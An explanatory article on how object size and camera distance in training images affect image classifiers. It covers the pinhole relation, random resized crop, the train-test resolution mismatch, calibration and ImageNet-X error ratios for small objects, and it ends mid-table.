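# Object size and distance in training images, and what zoom augmentation teaches image classifiers

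## How distance and zoom change a photograph

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, such as "dog" or "teapot", usually with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Developers give the network a training set, a large collection of correctly labeled images, and adjust its weights until its answers match the labels. They then check its accuracy on a test set of images not used in training.

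Many of these images are photographs, and people who photograph a dog tend to walk up to it or zoom in until it fills a good part of the frame. Dogs that are far away or very close to the lens are rarer in such collections. A classifier in a car or a security camera receives images that nobody has framed this way. One simple remedy is digital zoom, which means cropping and enlarging an existing photograph, or shrinking it and padding the border. Zoom augmentation applies random digital zoom to training images while keeping their labels. Whether this can work depends partly on optics and partly on how networks process size.

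### Why size is harder for a network than position

Most of a classifier is an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small final stage converts the embedding into a probability for each label. In a vision transformer, as *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes it, the encoder cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and combines the results into one list for the whole image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches. A dog 10 pixels wide can fit inside a single patch, while a dog 200 pixels wide spans about a dozen patches in each direction.

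Embeddings are also useful without labels. A search system can compare two images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Researchers can use the same measure to test whether an encoder produces similar embeddings for two pictures of one object.

The older design, still common, is the convolutional network. It slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. When an object moves to the right, the pattern of responses moves right too. Later stages pool responses over wider areas and discard some of the position. Ordinary convolutional networks largely tolerate shifts in an object's position. The sliding filters help, but much of this tolerance comes from the training data. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant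 to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trained seven networks on small items at one spot on a black canvas, then tested them on the same items elsewhere. Without earlier training, only one design, DenseNet-121, performed well on most of the datasets. Networks with earlier training on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, did better in every case. Biscione and Bowers attribute this to the random crops in that training, which had already shown the networks objects in many positions.

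Convolutional networks have no comparable built-in advantage for handling size. Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, point out that a network's fixed filter sizes, depth and pooling give it a preferred scale. If a dog's eye spans 8 pixels, filters in the early layers can detect its rim and highlight, and a later layer can learn that combination. If the eye is 80 pixels wide, a 3-by-3 filter covers only a featureless bit of iris. Enlarging the eye therefore changes which filters respond and at what depth, rather than just enlarging the pattern of responses. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, conclude that a convolutional network has no predictable response to a change of scale and has to learn any tolerance to size from its training images.

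Newer designs still have this problem. In *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer*, Rahman, Yang and colleagues (2025) resized a dog within its picture without changing the background, and the probability that a Swin transformer gave to the correct class varied with the dog's size. They added a correcting module to four pre-trained transformers, including Swin, which improved both accuracy and consistency under such resizing.

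Coverage, the range of sizes and distances at which a training set shows each class, therefore matters. Scale generalisation, correct classification at sizes absent from training, should also be tested rather than assumed.

### The pinhole relation

How large an object comes out in a photograph follows from similar triangles. Picture a camera as a box with a pinhole. A ray from the top of the dog and a ray from its feet cross at the pinhole and land on the image plane behind it. The dog's real size R and its distance Z form one triangle, and its image r and the focal length f (the gap between pinhole and image plane) form a smaller triangle of the same shape. So r/f = R/Z, or

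r = fR/Z.

If f is in pixels, r is too. Touvron and colleagues use this model and treat the object as a flat square facing the camera, which is crude but good enough here.

With a focal length f of 1,000 pixels, a dog 0.5 m across spans 1,000 × 0.5 / 2.5 = 200 pixels at a distance of 2.5 m. It spans 10 pixels at 50 m and 2,000 pixels at 0.25 m. If the frame is 1,000 pixels wide, the dog at 0.25 m is twice as wide as the picture, so only part of it fits. A frame of that width gives this camera a field of view of about 53 degrees, within the range of 40 to 60 degrees that Touvron and colleagues give for most cameras.

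Few classifiers receive the camera's image at full size. If the software first resizes the frame to 224 pixels, a common input size, the dog at 2.5 m shrinks to about 45 pixels and the dog at 50 m to just over 2. From here on, apparent size means the number of pixels an object spans in the image the network receives, after any resizing. Random resized crop, the standard training step that cuts out a random region and resizes it to a fixed input size, changes apparent size again. For simplicity, the dog example assumes a network that accepts the full 1,000-pixel frame.

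### Object-to-image ratio and object resolution

As the photographer walks away from the dog, the object-to-image ratio shrinks. *Needles in Haystacks* (Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues, 2019) defines this ratio as the area of the object divided by the area of the image. If we treat the dog as a square, the ratio is 4% at 2.5 m and 0.01% at 50 m. The paper reports that objects in ImageNet fill at least 1% of the image, so the dog's ratio at 50 m is a hundredth of that minimum.

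The other is object resolution, which is how much real detail of the dog the camera captured. One pixel covers 0.25 mm of the dog at a distance of 0.25 m, 2.5 mm at 2.5 m, and 5 cm at 50 m. At 50 m, an eye 2 cm wide is therefore smaller than a pixel.

Moving a camera toward or away from an object changes both the number of pixels across the object and its share of the frame, but each can change without the other. A sensor of the same size with four times as many pixels along each side, behind the same lens, captures four times as many pixels across a dog and leaves the dog's share of the frame unchanged. Pawlowski and colleagues instead kept a handwritten digit at 28 by 28 pixels and placed it on ever larger canvases, from 64 to 1,024 pixels wide, among other digits as clutter. The digit's share of the image area fell from 19.1% to 0.075% with no loss of detail in the digit.

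Meivar, Kedem and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Beyond Resolution* with computer-rendered objects on plain grey canvases. They also reversed the comparison by rendering each object at several distances, cropping every image tightly to the object, and enlarging the crops to one size. The object then filled every frame, but the crops from far away were still blurrier because enlargement adds no information.

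The right fix depends on why the network misses the distant dog. A sharper camera might help if the fur and eyes are no longer visible. If the problem is that the other 99.99% of the image dominates the embedding, a sharper camera will do little, but cropping to the dog may help a lot.

### Digital zoom compared with moving the camera

In the pinhole relation, a larger f and a smaller Z have the same effect on r, which is why digital zoom looks so much like a change of distance. *Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective*, a chapter in an online book on computational photography, shows that cropping a picture and enlarging the crop is geometrically the same as using a longer lens, except that the crop has fewer pixels. Neither a crop nor a longer lens can change the viewpoint, which sets the relative sizes of near and far things.

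If a bush 2 m wide stands 10 m behind the dog, a camera 2.5 m from the dog is 12.5 m from the bush. The bush then spans 160 pixels, a little less than the dog's 200. From 50 m away, the bush spans 33 pixels, over three times the dog's 10. Shrinking the 2.5 m photograph twentyfold also makes the dog 10 pixels wide, but it makes the bush 8 pixels wide instead of 33. Rahman and colleagues point out more generally that resizing scales the whole picture by one factor, while in real scenes each object's size changes by its own factor.

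The shrunken photograph also lacks the surroundings that a distant camera would have recorded. It is only 50 pixels wide, so the software has to fill the remaining 99.75% of the 1,000-pixel frame's area with grey, black or some other filler. A camera 50 m from the dog would have recorded a scene 50 m wide at the dog's distance, with grass, fences and perhaps other dogs. Shrinking reproduces the dog itself fairly accurately. If its nose is 15 cm nearer the camera than its ears, the nose appears 6% larger relative to the ears at 2.5 m and 0.3% larger at 50 m, a difference too small to see when the dog spans only 10 pixels.

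Enlarging has the opposite weakness. To bring the dog from 200 to 2,000 pixels, the software cuts out a patch 100 pixels wide and stretches it tenfold, estimating the new pixels from their neighbours. The resulting million pixels show no more detail in the fur than the original 10,000. The enlarged crop lacks the perspective of a close-up. With the camera 0.25 m from the nose, the nose would be magnified 60% more than the ears, but in the crop the difference stays at the original 6%. The crop also keeps the original focus, whereas a real lens at 0.25 m would probably blur much of the background (an effect photographers call focal blur).

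| Change to the 2.5 m photograph | Dog's width | Real detail | Surroundings | Perspective and focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the camera back to 50 m | 10 pixels | 5 cm per pixel | 50 m of scene | New viewpoint, new focus |
| Shrink twentyfold and pad | 10 pixels | About 5 cm per pixel | 2.5 m of scene, then padding | Same as at 2.5 m |
| Move the camera up to 0.25 m | 2,000 pixels, half in frame | 0.25 mm per pixel | 0.25 m of scene | New viewpoint, new focus |
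| Crop and enlarge tenfold | 2,000 pixels, half in frame | 2.5 mm per captured pixel | 0.25 m of scene | Same as at 2.5 m |

The geometry alone suggests that shrinking a photograph should give a decent distant dog in the wrong surroundings, and that enlarging it should give a poor close-up of the dog itself. How much either fault affects a network has to be tested. There may also be a limit to what any single method can achieve. The dog's apparent size varies by a factor of 200 between 50 m and 0.25 m, and Jansson and Lindeberg doubt that a network can treat objects alike over size factors of 100 or more, because a few blurred pixels have so little in common with an image filled with fur.

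### Calibration and shortcuts

An unfamiliar object size can harm a classifier's calibration as well as its accuracy. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that if a calibrated network gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 of them should be right. A classifier that mistakes a distant dog for a fox at 35% confidence does less harm than one that does so at 99%, because a person or another program can act on the low confidence.

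The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the fraction of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. For example, suppose 100 answers are split into two bins at 50% confidence. The lower bin has 20 answers with an average confidence of 0.40, and 6 are correct, so its accuracy is 0.30 and its gap is 0.10. The upper bin has 80 answers with an average confidence of 0.90, and 60 are correct, so its accuracy is 0.75 and its gap is 0.15. The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.14.

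ECE depends somewhat on how the bins are drawn, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the original definition left this choice ambiguous. A worse problem is that an ECE over a whole test set can hide poor calibration at particular object sizes. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers at 80% confidence. Of these, 80 concern large dogs and 72 are right, while 20 concern small dogs and only 8 are right. Altogether 80 are right, so the gap is zero, although the classifier gets most of the small dogs wrong. Detecting this requires computing ECE separately for each range of sizes.

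In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the time were markedly overconfident, more so than a much smaller, older network. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer model families were both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary photographs may still be poorly calibrated on objects of unusual size.

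A network can also classify images correctly by using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a training set in which nearly all the cows stand on grass. Detecting grass is then a good way to find cows, but it fails for a cow on a beach. They also built a toy problem with white stars and moons, in which a network could do equally well by using shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Their network used position. If it had counted pixels instead, a test set from the same source would not have revealed the shortcut, but one with random object sizes would have.

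Size can be a shortcut if one class usually appears larger than another. Digital zoom breaks that link when it varies the size of objects in every class, but it may introduce new cues. Shrinking a picture can leave a grey border around it, and resizing can leave pixel patterns that are often invisible to people. If developers zoom some classes more than others, these cues predict the label, and the network can learn to rely on them instead of the object itself.

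The evidence must establish whether a network that has seen distant and very close dogs only as simulated by resizing photographs will recognise them, with matching confidence, in photographs taken at those distances.

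## What random cropping does to object size in training

Most classifiers already train on digitally zoomed photographs, because the standard training step, random resized crop, is a digital zoom. It dates from 2015, when researchers used it to train a network called Inception. In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, Chou (2026) still calls it the de facto standard for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. The crop adds simulated close-ups to the training set but no distant views.

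### The steps of a random resized crop

PyTorch, a widely used software library for training networks, carries out these steps each time it loads a training photograph:

1. It draws an area fraction, usually between 0.08 and 1, with every value equally likely. A value of 0.08 means that the crop will cover 8% of the photograph.
2. It draws an aspect ratio (width divided by height) between 3/4 and 4/3, on a logarithmic scale so that wide and tall crops are equally common.
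3. It works out the crop's width and height from these two numbers. If the crop does not fit inside the photograph, it draws again, and after ten failures it takes a crop from the centre.
4. It picks a random position for the crop and cuts it out.
5. It resizes the crop to a fixed square, often 224 by 224 pixels, which stretches the picture a little if the crop was not square. The label stays the same.

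The software resizes each crop to 224 by 224 pixels, the same size it would use for the whole photograph. Because a crop is never wider or taller than the photograph, an object in it spans at least as many pixels as it would without cropping. A square crop with area fraction A enlarges lengths by a factor of 1/√A, which is about 3.5 at the lower bound of 0.08. Half of all crops enlarge objects by a factor of less than 1.4, about 18% by more than 2, and only 3% by more than 3.

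The dog photographed from 2.5 m spans 45 pixels when the software resizes the whole frame to 224 pixels. The smallest square crop is 283 pixels wide, compared with 1,000 for the frame. After resizing, the dog in that crop spans 158 pixels, as if the camera had been 0.7 m away. No random crop makes the dog as small as it would look from 3 m, let alone 50 m.

Small crops also often cut out some or all of the dog. If the dog is in the middle of the frame, about 55% of the smallest crops miss it completely and only about 1% contain all of it, yet the label is still "dog". Random resized crop therefore changes both the object's size and which part of it is visible, and telling the two effects apart requires separate training experiments.

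TensorFlow produces more small crops than libraries that choose the crop's area uniformly at random, because it chooses the height that way instead. With its default minimum crop area of 5% of the photograph, roughly 36% of crops from a square photograph cover less than a quarter of it, compared with 21% if the area were chosen uniformly. Chou noticed the difference while trying to reproduce another group's results, after the code had been essentially unchanged for nine years.

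To measure how much this matters, Chou trained 522 small vision transformers on ImageNet. The best lower bound depended on how long they trained. After 30 epochs (passes through the training set), PyTorch's version gave 69.7% accuracy with a lower bound of 0.25 and 67.1% with 0.025. After 300 epochs, the lower bound of 0.025 did better, with 79.8% accuracy compared with 78.9%. The smallest crops mattered most, and drawing more crops just above a high lower bound did not make up for leaving out the smaller ones. Developers who train for a long time therefore have a good reason to keep small crops, but these accuracies were measured on ordinary ImageNet photographs and are weak evidence about objects of unusual size.

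### Objects are smaller in testing than in training

Software usually prepares test photographs without random zoom. It resizes each photograph so that its shorter side is K_image pixels long (usually 256), then cuts out a central square K_test pixels wide (usually 224). The same object therefore appears at different sizes in training and testing, and Touvron and colleagues calculated the difference.

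Suppose that an object spans r pixels in a square photograph S pixels wide. In training, let σ be the square root of the area fraction, so that the crop is σS pixels wide. Resizing the crop to K_train pixels multiplies every length in it by K_train/(σS), and the object's apparent size becomes

r_train = r × K_train / (σS).

In testing, the software resizes the whole photograph to K_image pixels, and the central cut does not change the scale. So

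r_test = r × K_image / S.

Dividing the second by the first gives

r_test / r_train = σ × K_image / K_train.

The object's own size and the size of the photograph cancel out of the ratio between the object's size in a test image and its size in a training crop. With the usual settings, K_image/K_train is 256/224, or about 1.14, and σ lies between 0.28 and 1. An object in a test image can therefore be anywhere from about a third of its size in a training crop to 14% larger. It is larger only when compared with the largest quarter or so of training crops, which cover most of the photograph.

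For the average, we need the mean of σ. The software draws σ² evenly between σ₋² = 0.08 and σ₊² = 1, so

E[σ] = (2/3) × (σ₊³ − σ₋³) / (σ₊² − σ₋²) = (2/3) × (1 − 0.0226) / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.71.

Multiplying by 1.14 gives 0.81, which Touvron and colleagues state as about 0.80. On average, the network therefore has to recognise objects at about four-fifths of their size in training. TensorFlow tends to draw small crops, which makes the mismatch worse. With its default settings, the same calculation gives about 0.70 for a square photograph.

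### Why a higher test resolution helps and then hurts

If objects are too small at test time, one can enlarge the test images. Touvron and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, on 224-pixel crops and tested it at other resolutions. The size ratio in the table comes from the formula above, assuming that K_image grows in proportion to the test crop. The last column gives the accuracy after they retrained the final layers for each test resolution.

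| Test crop | Average test size / training size | Accuracy as trained | Accuracy with final layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 0.23 | 29.4% | 41.7% |
| 128 pixels | 0.46 | 65.4% | 67.7% |
| 224 pixels | 0.81 | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| 288 pixels | 1.04 | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| 384 pixels | 1.39 | 77.7% | 79.0% |
| 448 pixels | 1.62 | 76.6% | 78.4% |

Without retraining, accuracy is highest at 288 pixels, close to the size at which test objects appear as large as training objects. This fits the derivation, but larger test images also hold more real detail, which might equally explain the gain. So Touvron and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 with random crops of a fixed size, which vary an object's position but not its scale. Increasing the test size from 224 to 384 pixels lowered this network's accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, whereas the network trained with random resized crop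 had gained 0.7. The new network still gained 0.6 points at 256 pixels, so added detail may help a little, but most of the effect comes from the crop.

A comparison of the two networks also bears on distant objects. The one trained with random resized crop was 2.4 points better at 224 pixels and 6.0 points better at 384. At 128 pixels its lead was 1.9 points, and at 64 only 1.3. Random resized crop seems to have bought a good deal of tolerance to enlarged objects and hardly any to shrunken ones, as one would expect of a zoom that only enlarges. (The comparison is imperfect, because a lower test resolution shrinks the background along with the object and leaves the object-to-image ratio as it was.)

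A ResNet-50 that Touvron and colleagues trained on 64-pixel crops reached 63.2% accuracy on 64-pixel test images, while the network trained at 224 pixels reached only 29.4%. Missing detail is therefore not the main cause of the 224-pixel network's low accuracy on these small images.

Object size is one cause of the fall in accuracy above 288 pixels, and the way ResNet-50 averages its features is another. The network ends with 2,048 feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly each feature appears at each place, and it averages each map before the final layer assigns a label. Each map has 7 × 7 = 49 values at 224 pixels, 4 at 64 pixels and 196 at 448 pixels. An average over 4 values varies much more than one over 49, so when resolution dropped from 224 to 64 pixels, the share of averages that were exactly zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%.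 At 448 pixels the averages were closer together. The final layer had learned its weights from averages over 49 values, so either change gives it inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Touvron and colleagues corrected this by fine-tuning, or training an existing network a little further. They adjusted only the final layer and the last batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations, the numbers a layer passes on), using images prepared as in testing. The best accuracy rose to 79.0%, and the resolution that produced it rose to 384 pixels. A simple formula that restored the overall spread of the averages without retraining brought no gain. At 64 pixels, fine-tuning closed only about a third of the gap to the network trained at that resolution. The rest of the problem presumably lies in the earlier layers, whose filters had not been trained to respond to such small objects.

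These results are from 2019, and developers have since used the mismatch to save computing time. Touvron and colleagues themselves trained a network at 128 pixels, fine-tuned it for 224, and reached 77.1% accuracy, slightly higher than when they trained at 224 throughout. *Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems* (2025) proposes smaller training crops so that a network works well on small test images, which take less computation to process.

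Training on several resolutions at once also changes the average object size. In *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) resized each training crop to both 224 and 96 pixels and trained one ResNet-18 on both versions. Its accuracy was 1.6 points higher at 224 pixels and 0.8 points lower at 96 than that of networks trained at a single resolution. They argue that the 96-pixel copies lower the average object size in training, bringing it closer to the size in 224-pixel tests, while the 224-pixel copies push it further from the size in 96-pixel tests. They gave each resolution its own batch normalisation, so a simple shift in activations is a less likely explanation. Part of the gain at 224 pixels may still come from more varied training data.

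### Augmentations that shrink objects

Shrinking a photograph to make its objects smaller leaves space around it that the software has to fill. Zoom-out augmentation places the photograph on a larger blank canvas, then resizes the canvas to the network's input size. A canvas twice as wide as the photograph shrinks the dog from 45 pixels to 22. Its apparent size, share of the image and loss of detail are then about right for a dog at 5 m, but padding does not supply the real surroundings.

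Some recipes pad photographs for a different reason, to keep cropping from cutting anything off. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes a step that resizes each photograph by its longer side and fills the rest of the square with black. In a photograph one and a half times as wide as it is tall, objects then appear a third smaller than they would in the usual central crop at the same input size. The amount of shrinking depends only on the photograph's shape, so the network does not see each object at a random range of sizes.

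One can also enlarge the canvas without changing the object's pixels, as Meivar and colleagues did with grey canvases. The embeddings of the smallest canvas, which the object filled, and the largest, where it covered 1/36 of the area, had a cosine similarity of 0.77. As an augmentation, this would teach a network about objects that fill little of the frame but nothing about objects that span few pixels.

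Developers of object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in an image, commonly use scale jitter. It resizes the image by a random factor from a wide range, then crops the result if it is too large or pads it if it is too small. When it pads, scale jitter has the same weakness as zoom-out augmentation. Very large source images, such as those in *SelvaBox*, a dataset for finding tree crowns in aerial images of tropical forest, often make padding unnecessary.

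*SelvaBox* (2025) starts from forest image tiles 3,555 pixels wide, at 4.5 cm per pixel. It crops a square between 666 and 2,666 pixels wide and resizes it to between 1,024 and 1,777 pixels. The largest crop can be shrunk by a factor of up to 2.6, to 11.7 cm per pixel, and the smallest enlarged by a factor of up to 2.7, to 1.7 cm per pixel, though enlarging adds no detail. A shrunken tree crown still has real forest around it because the tile is much larger than the network's input. An ordinary photograph of a dog that fills most of the frame doesn't have that extra background.

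Finally, the software can resize the whole photograph to fewer pixels and give the network a smaller input, as Wang and colleagues did. This shrinks the dog along with everything else. The table compares each method with actually moving the camera away.

| Procedure | Pixels across the object | Share of the image | Captured detail | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the camera away | Fewer | Smaller | Less | More of the real scene |
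| Shrink the photograph and pad it | Fewer | Smaller | Less | Blank filler |
| Paste it unresized on a larger canvas | Unchanged | Smaller | Unchanged | Blank filler |
| Cut from a larger image and shrink | Fewer | Depends on the cut, never below that in the source | Less | Real, up to the edge of the source |
| Resize the whole photograph to a smaller input | Fewer | Unchanged | Less | Unchanged |

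None of the four procedures changes the viewpoint. This hardly matters for aerial pictures of fairly level ground, but it can matter a lot for pictures of a street or a room.

### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

Recent encoders differ in how much they rely on cropping, and those that learn from images alone still rely on it heavily. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an encoder trained without labels by comparing different crops of the same photograph. For each photograph, the software makes two large "global" crops, resized to 256 pixels, and eight small "local" ones, resized to 112 pixels. A student network processes all of the crops, while a teacher network, which is a slowly updated average of the student, processes only the global ones. Training adjusts the student to bring its output for a local crop closer to the teacher's output for a global crop.

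*Growing to See* (2026) describes a run based on this recipe, with global crops of 224 pixels covering 32% to 100% of the photograph and local crops of 96 pixels covering 5% to 32%. An object in a local crop can span between 0.76 and 1.9 times as many pixels as in the whole photograph at 224 pixels, so its size in pixels sometimes decreases. Its share of the image always increases, as long as the crop contains all of it. The training pushes the encoder to give similar outputs for views in which the object's share of the image's width differs by a factor of up to 4.5, but the widest view the encoder receives is the uncropped photograph.

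Global crops with these ranges have an average σ of 0.80. If the test images go through the usual resize to 256 pixels and central crop to 224, the size ratio is 0.92, so the mismatch is less than half what it was for ResNet-50. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) varied the crop scale in similar training and found that the best setting for classification was not the best for correspondence, which is matching points between two pictures.

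DINOv3's developers also varied scale by changing the patch coordinates, leaving the pixels unchanged. Each patch has coordinates between −1 and 1 that mark its place in the image, and during training the software multiplies them by a random factor between 0.5 and 2. This was meant to make the encoder robust to changes in resolution, scale and aspect ratio. A later training phase used global crops of 512 and 768 pixels. On ObjectNet, a test set with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, this phase improved accuracy at high resolutions and slightly reduced it at low ones. Wang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they added larger images to small ones.

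Encoders that learn from images and their captions mostly avoid random crops. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained their encoder on 10 billion images. For most of training, they resized each whole image to 256 by 256 pixels. They added local views only in the last 20% of training, for a separate objective. They still used the original image for caption matching because augmentation can weaken the match. For example, a crop of the grass no longer matches "a dog on the lawn". For caption matching, σ is therefore always 1. If test images are resized in the same way, objects are equally large in training and testing, and the mismatch reported in 2019 does not occur.

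The encoder's successors do the same. *SigLIP-HD by Fine-to-Coarse Supervision* (2026) prepares images the same way but raises the high-resolution version from 512 to 1,024 pixels, and *Let ViT Speak* (2026) uses only resizing and cropping as augmentation in its first stage. Adapting such encoders to a new task may bring back a slight mismatch in object size between training and testing. *SigLIP2 for aerial fire risk classification* (2026) used random crops of 80% to 100% of the area in training and a central crop of 90% in testing. If the 90% refers to width, as is customary, the formula gives a ratio of 1.05, so objects are slightly larger in testing.

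The mismatch in object size between training and testing remains when developers train with strong random resized crops and test at the training resolution. *Input Resolution Downsizing* describes this practice as typical for vision transformers. The mismatch is easy to fix, but the lack of distant views in training images is harder, and removing the random crop does not solve that problem.

Many newer encoders accept images at their native resolution, or close to it. *Patch n' Pack* (2023) introduced an early version, NaViT, and found that training at random resolutions matched or beat training at one fixed resolution, even in tests at that fixed resolution. Tschannen and colleagues trained a variant of SigLIP 2 this way, with a patch limit that ranges from 128 to 1,024. Between these limits, an object's width in pixels changes by a factor of 2.8, while its share of the image stays the same.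 *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a general shift from fixed to native resolution in the encoders of vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. *TuringViT* (2026) moves in stages from a limited range of resolutions to native resolution.

Native resolution helps with detail, since the dog at 50 m keeps its 10 pixels instead of being reduced to 2. It still fits inside one 16-pixel patch and fills 0.01% of the picture. The drawback is that apparent size now depends on the camera's pixel count, which resizing every photograph to one input size had prevented. A camera with more pixels gives the encoder a larger dog from the same scene, and the encoder has to learn to handle both sizes. Encoders trained at one resolution do this badly. *Mage-VL* (2026) reports that the fixed-resolution SigLIP 2 loses accuracy sharply on larger inputs, while an encoder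 trained at variable resolution kept improving up to 676 patches. *Mage-VL* attributes the loss to unfamiliar patch positions, but objects in the larger inputs also span more pixels than in training, so object size could be part of the reason.

Two other designs do change an object's share of the image, by cropping when the model is in use. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) cuts each large image into up to 12 tiles of 384 pixels and adds a thumbnail of the whole. If a small object falls inside one tile, its share of that tile is up to 12 times its share of the thumbnail. *FAVE* (2026) crops around the object and keeps crops of up to 224 pixels at their original size, so a small object stays small in pixels but fills most of the input. In its ImageNet tests, the crop comes from the dataset's annotations, so the encoder does not have to find the object.

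Encoders like SigLIP 2 learn mainly from whole images, so nearly all the distant dogs in their training data come from photographs taken from far away. The number of these photographs depends on how the dataset was collected, and neither tiling nor native resolution adds any.

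## Object size in photo collections and in classifiers' errors

The number of distant views in a training set depends on how people framed its photographs. Researchers often describe ImageNet as a collection of close-ups. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) remark that ImageNet's test images tend to be simple, clear and close up, and may therefore be too easy. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and they credit it to Recht and colleagues, who had built a second ImageNet test set and found that they could match the difficulty of the first only by choosing the photographs that paid annotators thought most obvious. Obvious photographs probably tend to contain large objects, but they need not.

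### How large objects are in ImageNet and COCO

Singh and Davis (2017), in *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection*, compared object sizes in ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that developers use to train and test object detectors. The median scale of an object relative to its image was 0.554 in ImageNet and 0.106 in COCO. Scale seems to be a ratio of lengths, since they also report that most COCO objects cover less than 1% of the image area, and 0.106 squared is about 1%.

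The table converts their figures into the dog example, assuming a square frame and the same camera as before.

| | Relative scale | Share of the image area | Width in a 224-pixel input | Distance of a dog 0.5 m across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, median | 0.554 | 31% | 124 pixels | 0.9 m |
| COCO, largest tenth begins at | 0.472 | 22% | 106 pixels | 1.1 m |
| COCO, median | 0.106 | 1.1% | 24 pixels | 4.7 m |
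| COCO, smallest tenth ends at | 0.024 | 0.06% | 5 pixels | 21 m |

So the median ImageNet object is larger than 90% of the objects in COCO. The median COCO object is about as small as the smallest that Pawlowski and colleagues report for ImageNet. The dog at 50 m has a relative scale of 0.01, well within the range of the smallest 10% of COCO objects.

Part of the gap comes from differences in annotation. COCO's annotators outlined objects of 80 kinds wherever they appeared, even a cup at the back of a room, while an ImageNet label names one object per photograph. Comparing ImageNet with only the largest object in each COCO photograph would better measure differences in framing, and I expect the gap would be smaller.

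Both medians also come from pre-2018, hand-annotated collections, so they may not reflect object sizes in the much larger collections used to train newer encoders such as SigLIP 2.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, report strong biases in both the size and the position of objects across ImageNet's classes. For the Tibetan terrier class, they marked the dog's eyes by hand in each photograph and measured the distance between them. Almost every photograph was a centred close-up of the face.

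They argue that a network can fit such a training set perfectly while tolerating changes only within this narrow range of sizes. To test this, they shifted 1,000 test photographs by a single pixel and counted how often a network's prediction changed. They also scored how typical each photograph was by comparing its embedding with those of the ten most similar training photographs. The prediction hardly ever changed for the most typical photographs but changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even though no person could have seen the shift.

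A "close-up" can show a whole object filling much of the frame, or only part of the object. A dog 0.9 m from the camera fills more than half the width of the frame, and all of it is visible. At 0.25 m, only half of its width fits. ImageNet has many photographs of well-framed objects, but it does not necessarily have many extreme close-ups of a flank or a paw. The terrier photographs fall between the two kinds, since they leave out most of the body but keep the part that best identifies the breed.

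### What the ImageNet-X annotators marked

In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) recorded such differences for all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, on which researchers usually report accuracy, and for 12,000 training images. A trained annotator compared each image with three prototypes of its class, the photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest confidence. The annotator ticked any of sixteen ways in which the image differed, then described the main difference in words.

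Three of the sixteen factors concern framing. "Smaller" means the object takes up only a small part of the scene, "larger" means it dominates the image, and "partial view" means the frame cuts off part of it. Annotators marked 5.7% of the validation images as "smaller", 3.0% as "partial view" and 0.8% as "larger". "Larger" is probably rare because the prototypes are already close-ups. In the training sample, the share marked "smaller" was 9.9%, so the figure is not very stable even within ImageNet.

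For most of their analysis, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues kept one factor per image, the one closest in meaning to the annotator's written description. This left 1,449 validation images under "smaller", 640 under "partial view" and 151 under "larger". They then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − accuracy on all images)

If a network gets 80% of all images right but only 70% of those marked "smaller", the ratio of the error rates is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. Images marked "smaller" are therefore 1.5 times as common among the network's mistakes as in the whole set. A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference.

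"Smaller" ranked near the middle of the sixteen factors in difficulty for supervised networks, networks trained without labels and networks trained with special robustness methods. Unusual textures, unusual breeds or subtypes, and objects hidden behind other things were harder, while "larger" and "partial view" were among the easier factors. For a series of ResNet-50 networks, the error rate on small-object images was roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times the overall error rate. A network that gets 24% of all images wrong would get about 34% to 38% of the small-object images wrong.

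Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also split the results by groups of classes for four networks. Two of these, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), learned from labels. The other two, SimCLR (a ResNet) and DINO (a transformer), learned without labels.

| Factor and class group | ResNet-50 | SimCLR | ViT | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, furniture | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Smaller, coverings (things that cover or shelter) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
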